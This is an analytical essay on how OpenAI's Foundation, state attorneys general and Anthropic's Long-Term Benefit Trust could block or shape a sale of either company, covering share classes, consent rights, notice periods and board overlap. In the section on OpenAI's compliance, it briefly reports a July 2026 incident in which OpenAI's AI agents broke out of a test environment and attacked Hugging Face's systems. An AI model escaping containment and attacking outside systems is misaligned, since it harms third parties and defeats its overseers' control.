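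One example of a neutral-looking rule comes from Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. Fried and Reiter recount that a later parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a retroactive nine-year term limit on the independent directors. The limit disqualified three of them, including the chair, who had fought Unilever for years. The former directors have challenged the change in court. A term limit at OpenAI Group could similarly disqualify the directors the Foundation most wanted to keep, although the Foundation would choose their successors.

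### Class B shares and the power to remove directors

The Foundation's veto over new voting stock does not cover Class B shares that OpenAI Group issues in an acquisition "or similar transaction". OpenAI Group can also authorise more Class B stock without the Foundation's consent. The exception lets the company pay for acquisitions with shares, as companies normally do. But a large enough acquisition can have the same effect as a sale, by giving the acquired company's owners most of OpenAI Group's shares.

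Suppose OpenAI Group bought a large rival and paid in Class B shares, leaving the rival's owners with 60% of OpenAI Group. The Foundation's stake would fall from 22.3% to about 9%. If the deal were a merger, the Foundation's right to block sales would probably apply, because OpenAI's old stockholders would have lost their majority. If OpenAI Group instead exchanged its shares for the rival's, the usual definition of a change of control might not cover the deal. In either case, the Class N stock would still carry a majority in director elections, so the new owners could not appoint any directors despite holding most of the equity.

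The California agreement gives the Foundation "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors but only "the power" to remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, Article V of the charter also lets other stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The board has nine members, so the limit is three in that period.

Accounts of the charter differ on whether the Foundation's ordinary shares are counted in the two-thirds vote. Fried and Reiter describe a vote that excludes them. Not For Private Gain includes them in the total, which makes removal harder. With the Foundation's stake at 22.3%, removal would require the agreement of holders of about 52% of all ordinary shares on the first reading and 67% on the second. Since the Foundation would presumably vote no, the second reading would require yes votes from holders of about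 86% of the remaining shares.

Fried and Reiter think the investors' power to remove directors has "little bite", because the Foundation can immediately replace a removed director with someone it likes just as well. Not For Private Gain takes the power more seriously, because investors could use it against directors who put the mission ahead of profit. Both can be right, since a director may behave differently if she knows investors can remove her, even if they cannot choose her successor.

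The investors' power to remove directors is most dangerous in the short gap before the Foundation fills the empty seats. If five of the nine directors opposed a merger and four supported it, investors could remove three of the opponents. The remaining directors could then approve the merger by four votes to two. OpenAI Group still couldn't sign the agreement, because the Foundation's right over sales does not depend on who sits on the company's board.

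### Giving up the Class N stock

All of these protections depend on the Foundation keeping its Class N stock. The California agreement leaves the decision to relinquish it, "if ever", to the Foundation's board. If the board relinquished the stock, the six consent rights would end and the other stockholders would elect the directors. OpenAI Group would then be open to a merger or a proxy contest, much like the ordinary PBC in the earlier example.

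So a buyer could ask the Foundation to give up its Class N stock first and then negotiate a merger with a new board, without needing the Foundation to approve the merger. The Foundation might prefer this if it wanted to sell its ordinary shares and leave the business altogether. The Foundation must give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control.

### A buyer with every other share

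Suppose a software company buys every share of OpenAI Group except the Foundation's, including those held by Microsoft and employees. The company now owns about 77.7% of OpenAI Group. The Foundation opposes the takeover and still holds the remaining 22.3% and the Class N stock.

The buyer would receive 77.7% of any dividends. It could remove three directors a year and sue over the board's balancing duty. It could also vote down any merger the Foundation favoured, assuming Class N stock carries no extra votes on mergers.

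A buyer could not elect a director, however many shares it bought. It could not start a merger without the board, and its stake would be below the 90% needed to absorb the company without a vote. It also could not sell OpenAI's models to itself or rewrite the mission, because both require the board to act and the Foundation to approve.

The buyer might be able to do more through the bylaws, which stockholders can amend without the board's agreement under section 109 of the General Corporation Law. It could use its votes to adopt a term limit or set qualifications for directors. The Foundation would object that the new bylaw harmed it disproportionately. The buyer might answer that the consent right restricts what OpenAI Group does, not how its stockholders vote. That argument is weak, because a bylaw belongs to the corporation no matter who votes for it, but it could keep the parties in court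 for some time.

This buyer would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on a company it could not run, so a sensible bidder would approach the Foundation before buying anything. With its stake valued at $190 billion, the Foundation would receive an extra $57 billion from a 30% premium.

### Who decides for the Foundation

The Foundation has ten directors, who choose their own successors. All but one also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The exception, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings as an observer. The agreements with the attorneys general require a second director to serve only on the Foundation's board by late October 2026, and Not For Private Gain reported in September that OpenAI had not designated one. OpenAI says the boards overlap "to avoid fragmented governance".

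The same people would therefore consider a sale twice, under different duties. As directors of OpenAI Group, they must balance the mission against other interests, as any PBC board must. As directors of the Foundation, they must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission", in the words of the California agreement. A high price could justify approving a sale as Group directors, but as Foundation directors they can give it weight only to the extent that the money would serve the mission.

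Under the charter, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety and security issues. The Safety and Security Committee also has an approval right over the company's actions "relating to safety and security". A sale to a buyer with a poor safety record would seem to raise such issues, so the committee might have its own veto. But OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words, as Not For Private Gain notes, and a company that wanted to sell could argue that they cover the release of models and not the sale of shares. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models, but he described no decision about a transaction.

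Six votes can carry a decision on a board of ten. If six of the directors who sit on both boards want to sell, they can approve the deal as directors of OpenAI Group and then approve it again on the Foundation's behalf. Kolter could object, but his vote alone could not stop them.

Critics conclude that the arrangement protects OpenAI against outsiders but not against its own leaders. *Not For Private Gain* argues that if most of the directors were loyal to the company first, the Foundation's powers would mainly help them resist large stockholders such as Microsoft. It cites a *Financial Times* report from February 2025, days after Musk's offer, that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit such powers, possibly to fend off an unsolicited bid. Founders of other companies use special voting stock for the same purpose.

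The Foundation's veto relies on independent directors, and their outside interests also make their independence less clear. Not For Private Gain says that six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs a company that builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined in July 2026, lead banks that are OpenAI customers. These ties don't mean that the directors would favour a sale, and a customer might well fear a new owner.

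Taylor also testified at the Musk trial that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization" and that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so this is weak evidence of how he would vote on a sale. Still, a board that saw its main job as giving away money could regard a cash offer as a success, because another $57 billion would fund a great deal of medical and safety research. If the board saw its job as overseeing a dangerous technology, it would have to consider whether anything the money could buy would replace that oversight.

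The Foundation may also lack the means to judge a proposed sale independently. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee OpenAI Group. It has no chief executive, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Foundation's board has separate lawyers. In a sale, the Foundation's directors might depend on valuations and legal advice from the company proposing the deal.

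A director who sits on both boards cannot rely on the balancing rules that protect her at OpenAI Group when she approves a sale for the Foundation, and the attorneys general can enforce her duty to the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that because the Foundation controls OpenAI Group, it may owe duties to the company's other investors when it uses a veto. They doubt that those duties would restrain it much, since the PBC rules allow profit to come second. An investor who wanted a sale would therefore struggle to force the Foundation to agree.

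Fried and Reiter also dispute the assumption that such directors will be too weak. They warn that directors who answer to nobody may do too much, harming both the investors and the mission. They cite Ben & Jerry's and the dismissal of Altman in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors risked the whole company and most of them then lost their seats. They think this risk remains because the 2025 legal structure gives the Foundation's directors much the same freedom.

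That history is good evidence that a nonprofit board can defy its investors and executives, but weaker evidence about the present board. Of the four directors who held out in 2023, only Adam D'Angelo remains, and the nonprofit chose the other current directors after staff and investors forced Altman's return.

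## Can the attorneys general stop a sale of OpenAI?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can ask a judge to stop the OpenAI Foundation from agreeing to a sale of OpenAI, but they cannot veto the sale themselves. Each has a right to at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control. To win in court, a state would probably have to show that the Foundation's directors were breaching their duties to the charity.

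### Why states supervise charities

An ordinary company's stockholders can sue when directors misuse its assets, but a charity has no owners, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too loosely defined to go to court. American states therefore give the task of suing to their attorneys general, who are their chief legal officers. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of nonprofit corporations, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity".

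Delaware has this role because the Foundation is incorporated there, and California has it because the Foundation operates there. In the recitals of the California agreement, the California Attorney General (2025) relies on the state's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. Under the act, the Attorney General supervises charitable trusts, makes sure that charities follow their articles of incorporation, and protects their assets. The act also covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, as the Foundation does.

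California and Delaware would judge the Foundation's directors by much the same standard, because the California agreement defines the directors' duties by Delaware law. OpenAI Group is a business, so neither attorney general supervises it as a charity. They can intervene in a sale only through their authority over the Foundation, which must approve most sales. If the Foundation approves one, a state can argue that the directors are misusing a charity's property and powers, but the states have nothing to challenge if it rejects the buyer.

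The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, have already changed one OpenAI transaction without suing. The Delaware Department of Justice credits their "engagement and prompting" for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* is more critical, arguing that the law allowed the restructuring only if the new structure served the mission better than the old one, and that two elected officials had the power to block it and chose not to. Both accounts suggest that the attorneys general prefer negotiating concessions to going to trial.

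### What the Foundation must report

Under paragraph 19 of the California agreement, the Foundation must give the Attorney General at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the mission in OpenAI Group's charter
- a charter amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially reduce its Class N rights in some other way
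- a move of either organisation's headquarters out of California

The last item reflects the politics of 2025, when OpenAI executives privately raised the possibility of leaving California if the restructuring failed, according to Obsolete. Altman, however, said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued. California's legal claim to supervise the Foundation depends on the Foundation having business or assets in the state, so a move could also weaken that claim.

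The duty to give notice is narrower than the Foundation's right to approve sales. Paragraph 19 does not mention asset sales, so the Foundation could approve the sale of a large product line without telling California first. It is less clear whether selling all the company's models would require notice, because the agreement does not define "change of control". The same stockholders would still own OpenAI Group and the same directors would run it, but the buyer would have the business, so California could argue that the sale was a change of control.

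Paragraph 19 also does not mention the Foundation giving up its Class N stock. This ought to count as a change of control, because the other stockholders would then elect the board. A court would probably see little difference between surrendering the stock and "consenting" to the change, since control could not pass that way without the Foundation's agreement. A lawyer could still object that the Foundation would be acting rather than consenting.

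The states might hear about such plans anyway. Under the California agreement, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the Attorney General's office twice a year, and senior people at OpenAI Group must be available every quarter.

### How the Delaware statement compares

In their September review, the advocates at Not For Private Gain (2026) match the California agreement to the Delaware statement paragraph by paragraph.

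| Subject | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters in California | 1 | No equivalent |
| Foundation's power to appoint and remove directors | 2 | 1 |
| Same mission for both organisations | 3 | 2 |
| Publication of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | 4 | 3 |
| Duties of the Foundation's directors | 5 | 4 |
| Charitable assets held in California | 6 | No equivalent |
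| The six consent rights | 7 | 5 |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | 8 | 6 |
| Powers and chair of the Safety and Security Committee | 9–11 | 7–9 |
| Reducing risks to teenagers and others | 12 | 10 |
| Staff and resources for the Foundation | 13 | 11 |
| A second director only on the Foundation's board | 14 | 12 |
| Independence and committees of OpenAI Group's board | 15–16 | 13–14 |
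| Annual public reports | 17 | 15 |
| Regular meetings with the state | 18 | 16 |
| 21 days' notice | 19 | 17 |
| Experts at the Foundation's expense | 20 | 18 |
| Training for directors on both boards | 21 | 19 |

For a sale, the two notice clauses differ only in that a move of headquarters triggers California's and not Delaware's.

The documents differ more in legal form. California's is a contract that both sides signed, while Delaware's is a statement by the Attorney General that she does not object to the restructuring, which she issued on the condition that OpenAI make its commitments. According to Obsolete, both states' decisions not to object depend on OpenAI meeting the conditions, and both states reserve the right to go to court. If the Foundation skipped the notice, California could sue for breach of the agreement. Delaware could argue that OpenAI had broken a condition of its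 statement, but might be safer relying on its general powers over charities.

### When the 21 days begin

Paragraph 20 of the California agreement requires the Foundation's notice to include "all material facts". An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so it does not start the 21 days. The Attorney General can also ask for further material information, which the Foundation must supply promptly. The agreement does not specify who decides whether a notice is complete, so a disagreement would have to go to court.

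The Attorney General can also hire experts for the review at his sole discretion, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable direct costs, including administrative costs. The agreement refers to having such experts "under contract", which suggests that the state could hire them before any sale is proposed.

OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's approval before it signs a merger agreement, so the 21 days should run before signing. The following timeline is for a hypothetical merger in 2027.

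| Date | Event | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 1 March | OpenAI Group and the buyer sign a nonbinding letter of intent | No notice is due, because the Foundation has not consented to anything |
| Friday 5 March, 6 p.m. | The Foundation sends its notice to California | A notice that arrives after 5 p.m. counts from the next business day, Monday 8 March |
| Wednesday 17 March | The state finds that the notice left out the buyer's pay offers to OpenAI executives | If those offers are material, the 21 days never started |
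| Monday 22 March | The Foundation sends a complete notice | The 21 days start |
| Friday 9 April | Last working day before the period ends | A state that wants to stop the consent itself needs a court order by now |
| Monday 12 April | The Foundation consents and OpenAI Group signs the merger agreement | The state can still sue to stop the merger |
| Tuesday 13 April | OpenAI Group sends notice of a stockholder meeting | Delaware law requires at least 20 days |
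| Monday 3 May | Stockholders approve and the companies file the merger | Last chance to stop the merger before it takes effect |

In this example, the state has three weeks before signing and another three between signing and closing. A real merger of this size would probably take much longer, because competition authorities would review it.

California could still sue after 3 May, since the 21 days are only a notice period. Section 12596 of its Government Code gives the Attorney General ten years to sue a charity or its directors to recover charitable property. If the claim arose when the Foundation consented, the state would have until April 2037. But by then the buyer would have run the company for almost a decade, so only a lawsuit filed before closing would be likely to preserve the Foundation's control.

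### Notice or approval?

The California agreement requires the state to be notified but doesn't give it a right to approve. Paragraph 19 requires only "prior written notice" to the Attorney General. The drafters knew how to write a veto, because paragraph 7 requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's "prior written approval" for certain actions. If the state does nothing within the 21 days, the Foundation can consent.

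One phrase in paragraph 20 suggests that the Attorney General might have the power to refuse a sale. Under that paragraph, the Foundation must pay the cost of reviewing a transaction and "making the determination". Nearly the same words appear in section 5919 of California's Corporations Code, which covers sales of nonprofit hospitals and other health facilities. Those sales do need the Attorney General's consent, and the drafters may have copied the cost clause without copying the power to refuse. The "determination" could simply be the state's decision whether to sue. OpenAI could also argue strongly that a phrase about expenses doesn't create a veto over a sale worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

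Notice can still have some of the effect of a veto. A buyer may not want to commit hundreds of billions of dollars while a state threatens to sue, and the Foundation's directors may prefer to change the terms. The state could ask for a higher price, promises about safety, or an independent body to hold the proceeds.

But 21 days is little time to prepare a credible threat. Delaware's review of the restructuring took 384 days, from 9 October 2024 to 28 October 2025, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation of a year and a half. California received formal notice of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025 and was able to sign its agreement on 27 October, 17 days after the first notice, because it had already done most of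 the work. If an unexpected buyer appeared, the state would know OpenAI well but might know little about the buyer or the terms.

### What a state would have to prove

California could fairly easily prove that the Foundation had failed to give proper notice. It would need to show when the Foundation consented and when, if ever, the Foundation sent a complete notice. Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

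Winning that case might not achieve much. The agreement sets no penalty for failing to give notice and does not invalidate a consent given without it. A judge could order the Foundation to give notice and wait 21 days, but the Foundation could then consent again. The order would help mainly by giving the state time to prepare a case about the directors' duties.

That second case would be harder to win. The directors must serve the mission and act with the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires, but Delaware courts normally presume that directors made an informed decision in good faith. A state would have to overcome that presumption, for example by showing that the directors had a conflict of interest, ignored important information or were not trying to serve the mission.

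The directors could defend a sale by pointing to the research the proceeds would fund. The state could answer that no grant would make up for losing control over OpenAI's systems. A judge might find this persuasive and still hesitate to overrule directors who had considered the point carefully.

A state would probably do better to challenge the directors' independence. If most of the directors who approved a sale had a personal interest in it, a Delaware court could require them to prove that the deal was fair to the charity. The overlap between the two boards would help the state, and the directors' outside investments might too. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published for the agreement's first anniversary, points to OpenAI's $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, about two months after the restructuring. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, a member of both boards,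 personally held shares in Cerebras. If OpenAI's buyer were a large Cerebras customer or shareholder, a state would want to know how the sale would affect the value of those shares, though the shareholdings don't show that any of the three would profit improperly from a sale.

The state would also examine how the Foundation's directors reached their decision. If they relied on OpenAI Group's lawyers and bankers, met once and never asked what the buyer planned to do about safety, the state would have a better case than if they had hired their own advisers and rejected earlier offers.

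Delaware would presumably bring such a case in its Court of Chancery. California could use its own charity law, and the agreement does not prevent this. Bonta's promise not to object covers only the 2025 restructuring, and in paragraph 28 the Attorney General "reserves all rights and waives none". In paragraph 23, both sides reserve their rights over any other transaction or lawsuit, so OpenAI could argue in court that California's powers don't extend to a particular sale.

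The attorneys general decide whether to sue. Musk asked California for relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name. In April 2025, OpenAI told the federal court that the Attorney General had refused (*Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025).

### What a court could order

Before a merger closes, a court can issue an injunction forbidding the Foundation to consent or the parties to complete the deal. Obsolete notes that the judge in Musk's case had indicated she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. After closing, a court with power over charities can generally make directors repay losses, remove them from office or put charitable money under independent control. It can in principle undo a transaction, but judges are reluctant to do so once thousands of investors have received their money and two businesses have combined.

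Past practice suggests that a state might settle for protecting the charity's money. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reports that Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that began as a nonprofit, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Eyes On OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to force a similar transfer of OpenAI's assets to an independent charity.

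That remedy worked for Blue Cross because the stock could pay for health programmes whoever owned the insurer. It fits OpenAI less well because the buyer would still decide how to develop and release the models, even if a state made sure that the Foundation received full value for its shares and put independent trustees in charge of the proceeds. To protect the mission as the Foundation describes it, the state would have to stop the sale or obtain promises from the buyer. A later section considers whether such promises would hold.

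### Has OpenAI kept its side?

No sale has tested the notice clause. Two advocacy groups, Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, wrote the September 2026 review for Not For Private Gain. They knew of no event that would have required notice, and found that OpenAI Group had not amended its charter since the restructuring. They rated 20 commitments in the California agreement as follows.

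| Rating | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters, the Foundation's Class N powers |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The six consent rights, advance notice, meetings with the states |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Safety decisions based only on the mission, resources for the Foundation, independent directors |
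| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees and conflict-of-interest policy |
| Not yet due | 2 | Second Foundation-only director, first annual report |

"Presumed" mostly means that the reviewers saw no sign of a breach and could not check. For example, nothing about the content or frequency of the meetings with the attorneys general is public. These groups had opposed the restructuring, so they had reason to look for failures, but they had no access to OpenAI's records. Their review is therefore more useful for finding visible problems than for confirming that OpenAI complied.

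The low rating on safety decisions followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI Report Card* notes that the California Attorney General's office is investigating. The investigation will give the state information about how the Foundation supervises the business. Although it does not directly concern a sale, that information could be useful evidence if the Foundation later claimed to have weighed a buyer's safety record carefully.

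OpenAI met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director about six weeks early, when Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board on 9 September 2026. He would also join the Safety and Security Committee, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). Christiano said at the time that he saw a significant risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level.

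The California agreement leaves a small doubt about whether appointing a new director was enough. Paragraph 14 says that at least one "current" director besides the committee's chair will serve only on the Foundation's board. If "current" means someone who was a director in October 2025, an existing member should have left OpenAI Group's board. The Delaware Department of Justice describes the commitment as two Foundation directors who do not serve on OpenAI Group's board, which Christiano's appointment clearly satisfies. The *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics, also accepts that the appointment met the minimum.

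His arrival brings the Foundation's board to eleven members, nine of whom also sit on OpenAI Group's board. Six votes are still a majority, so Christiano and Kolter could not block a sale alone. But they could put their objections on the record, and a state that later sued would have two well-informed witnesses.

OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission "at least annually". Not For Private Gain had seen none by September but expected the first one soon, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025. The agreement gives no exact date, so OpenAI could argue for a somewhat later one. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI has since published the report.

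### Who can end the agreement

The California agreement has no expiry date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing. An attorney general could therefore agree to release OpenAI from every commitment, including the duty to give notice, and the agreement does not require a court's approval or a public hearing. OpenAI might ask for changes before a stock market listing or a sale, and the answer would depend on who was attorney general at the time.

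Bonta and Jennings have both promised to watch the company. Not For Private Gain quotes Jennings's warning in October 2025 that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The terms that the two attorneys general won in 2022 end in January 2027. The winners of the November 2026 elections for both offices will then decide whether to enforce the agreements, and Bonta's and Jennings's promises will not bind a successor.

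## What power does Anthropic's trust have over a sale?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can change who sits on the company's board, but it has no publicly known right to veto a sale. A merger needs the board's approval before stockholders can vote on it, so the trustees would have to act through the directors they elect. The OpenAI Foundation has more power over a sale because it appoints all of its company's directors and has its own right to approve most sales.

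### How Anthropic set up the Trust

Anthropic began planning the Trust soon after its founding. The documents for its Series A round in 2021 provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would start electing directors in 2023, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The company revised the design with lawyers and academics before creating the Trust in 2023, at the close of its Series C round.

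The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law. Most trusts hold property for particular people, but the trustees of a purpose trust pursue a stated aim. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that its aim mirrors the company's own. The trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects.

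This wording gives Anthropic's trustees more freedom to support a sale than the OpenAI Foundation's directors have under their duty to the mission. The trustees are supposed to want a responsible balance that includes stockholders' financial interests, so they can count a high price as a benefit in itself.

The Trust has five places for voting trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. (A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with narrow powers that keep the Trust under Delaware law.) Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search:

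- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a research institute
- Kanika Bahl, who led Evidence Action, a global health charity
- Neil Buddy Shah, chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chaired the Trust
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board three years later
- Zach Robinson, interim chief executive of Effective Ventures US, a charity

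Anthropic picked the original trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. They must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive, so the company can lobby over new members, but it has no vote on them.

### How the Trust reached a majority

The Trust's Class T stock at first let it elect one of Anthropic's five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. A reader's comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter as setting the increase to three for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and the Trust gained the right to elect a majority in November 2024.

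The trustees used their right to elect directors later than they could have. They were due to elect their first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce their choice, the technology executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. The company first announced a Trust-appointed board majority on 14 April 2026, about 17 months after the Trust became entitled to one, when it said the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan. Anthropic describes him as a physician-scientist and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

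By then the board had seven members, so a majority meant four. Kingston, a business ethics professor writing on the forum LessWrong, tried to work out which four directors Anthropic was counting toward the Trust's majority. Kreps, Narasimhan and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings were clear cases. Kingston first guessed that the fourth was Chris Liddell, a former White House official who had joined in February. He later thought it more likely to be Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. If his later guess was right, the Trust's majority depended on someone who helped run the company.

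Kreps left the board on 22 May, 38 days after the announcement. By Kingston's count, the board then had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by the stockholders. An evenly split board cannot approve a merger, so three loyal Trust-elected directors could still have blocked one, but they could no longer outvote the others.

Anthropic changed the arrangement again for its stock market listing. The Trust now has four appointments on a board of seven, but a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of them, according to the law professor Jesse Fried in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an AI-assisted digest of press reports, reports that the Trust elects three directors directly and other stockholders elect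 three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee.

KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust can elect most of its board. This exemption lets Amodei, a founder, help decide who fills one of the Trust's seats. Fried told The New York Times, in an article republished by The Irish Times, that the changes "watered down" the Trust's authority without fundamentally altering how Anthropic is governed.

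### Who the trustees are now

Shah still chairs the Trust. Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024, and months later the Trust had not replaced either of them. In mid-2026, Kingston listed only three trustees: Shah, the foreign policy expert Richard Fontaine, and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. His list omits Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, whose appointment Anthropic had announced.

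The Irish Times describes the Trust as having five members at the time of the listing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says it "is intended to have" five trustees, so some seats may have been vacant. If the trustees decide by majority and only three are in office, two people could decide how the Trust responds to an offer for a company worth more than $1 trillion.

Neither Christiano nor Matheny has an obvious successor as a specialist in AI safety. Kingston thought the trustees he listed could represent foreign policy and economic concerns well but were weaker on the danger of losing control over AI systems. He did note that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about that danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calls the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Such trustees might be good at spotting a buyer with weak finances or troubling foreign ties,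 but they would probably need outside advice to judge whether a buyer could safely develop Anthropic's next model.

### What the trustees could do about a sale

The Trust's main power is to elect and remove Class T directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and Class T stock generally carries no vote on other stockholder matters, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Stockholders normally vote on mergers, so the trustees would probably have no say in that vote.

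The Trust had a right to advance notice of some transactions. When it created the Trust, Anthropic said that Class T stock included "protective provisions" requiring notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. Zach Stein-Perlman obtained Anthropic's charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. In AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he reported that Anthropic had to give the Trust five calendar days to intervene before selling or transferring stock with at least half of the total voting power.

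Stein-Perlman would have preferred a 2% threshold, though he admitted he did not know what downsides that would have for the company. With a 50% threshold, Anthropic could have issued a 40% voting stake to a technology company without triggering that clause.

Five days is much less than the 21 days that the attorneys general get before the OpenAI Foundation consents to a change of control. But Anthropic's trustees could act by replacing directors, whereas a state would need a court order to stop the Foundation. Delaware law lets stockholders act by written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter says otherwise. If Anthropic's charter lets the Trust do this, the trustees could remove a director within a day.

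The timing of the notice may be a more serious problem than its length. Shares in a merger change hands at closing, often months after the parties sign, so under the clause Stein-Perlman describes, the trustees might receive their five days' notice after Anthropic was already bound to sell. Another notice provision may cover the signing of a merger agreement, since Anthropic's general description is broad enough to include one.

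The trustees' agreement with Anthropic also lets them request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, Morley and colleagues write. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding clearly unreasonable expense. This right would help trustees who had heard rumours of a bid, and perhaps let them hire their own advisers. It would not help trustees who had no reason to suspect a bid.

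It is unconfirmed whether the notice clause survived in the charter that Anthropic adopted for its listing. Press accounts of the prospectus describe the Trust's power over directors but mention no veto over a merger. Anthropic told investors that its structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, relaying a CNBC report. That difficulty could come from the Trust's influence over the board, the founders' control of most stockholder votes, or both.

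Anthropic's 2024 charter seemed to protect the Class T stock itself. Stein-Perlman read it to mean that the stock would exist until the Trust chose to convert it, and that Anthropic could not take away the holder's powers in the meantime. He doubted this reading because another article of the charter set out how the company could change those powers. If that reading was correct, the trustees could still give up their control voluntarily, as the OpenAI Foundation can. A merger into a new company without Class T stock would raise the question that Delaware's Supreme Court faced in *Avatex*, where the answer depended on whether the protective wording mentioned mergers.

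### How stockholders could overrule the Trust before the listing

Anthropic meant the Trust to be reversible. In 2023 the company called it an experiment and said that people rarely get something like this right on the first try. It expected the trustees to agree most changes with the board or the stockholders, but it also included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

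The thresholds come from the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained. Stockholders could use either the separate group votes or the single vote shown in the table. Neither option counted Class T stock or nonvoting preferred shares.

| Period | Separate group votes | Single vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until November 2025 | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of all voting power |
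| From November 2025 | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A preferred stock, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock | 85% of all voting power |

Until November 2025, the group votes needed only simple majorities, which fits poorly with Anthropic's public description of "sufficiently large supermajorities". Stein-Perlman called the description "odd and misleading" if it referred to these rules.

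The later thresholds were much harder to meet. In the single vote, holders of just over 15% of the voting power could protect the Trust by withholding support for a change. In the group votes, two founders could probably have done so. Financial Express reported that each of the seven founders held between about 241 million and 245 million shares in September 2026. If their voting shares were also nearly equal under the old charter, five founders would have held about 71% of the founders' stock and six about 86%, so six of the seven would have had to agree.

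A charter amendment to change the Trust's powers also needed the approval of at least 75% of the board. That meant four of five directors, or six of seven, so any two could block it. Once the Trust had elected two directors, stockholders could not rewrite the Class T provisions unless at least one of those directors agreed.

But the Trust also depends on a separate document, the Trust Agreement, which Anthropic had not published when Stein-Perlman wrote. Morley and colleagues say that the charter, the Trust Agreement and the other main contracts all had the same amendment rules, which let a supermajority of stockholders act without the trustees. They do not mention a board vote. If the Trust Agreement did not require one, stockholders could have amended it to replace the trustees, without changing the charter. The new trustees could then have used the Class T stock to elect directors who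 favoured a sale.

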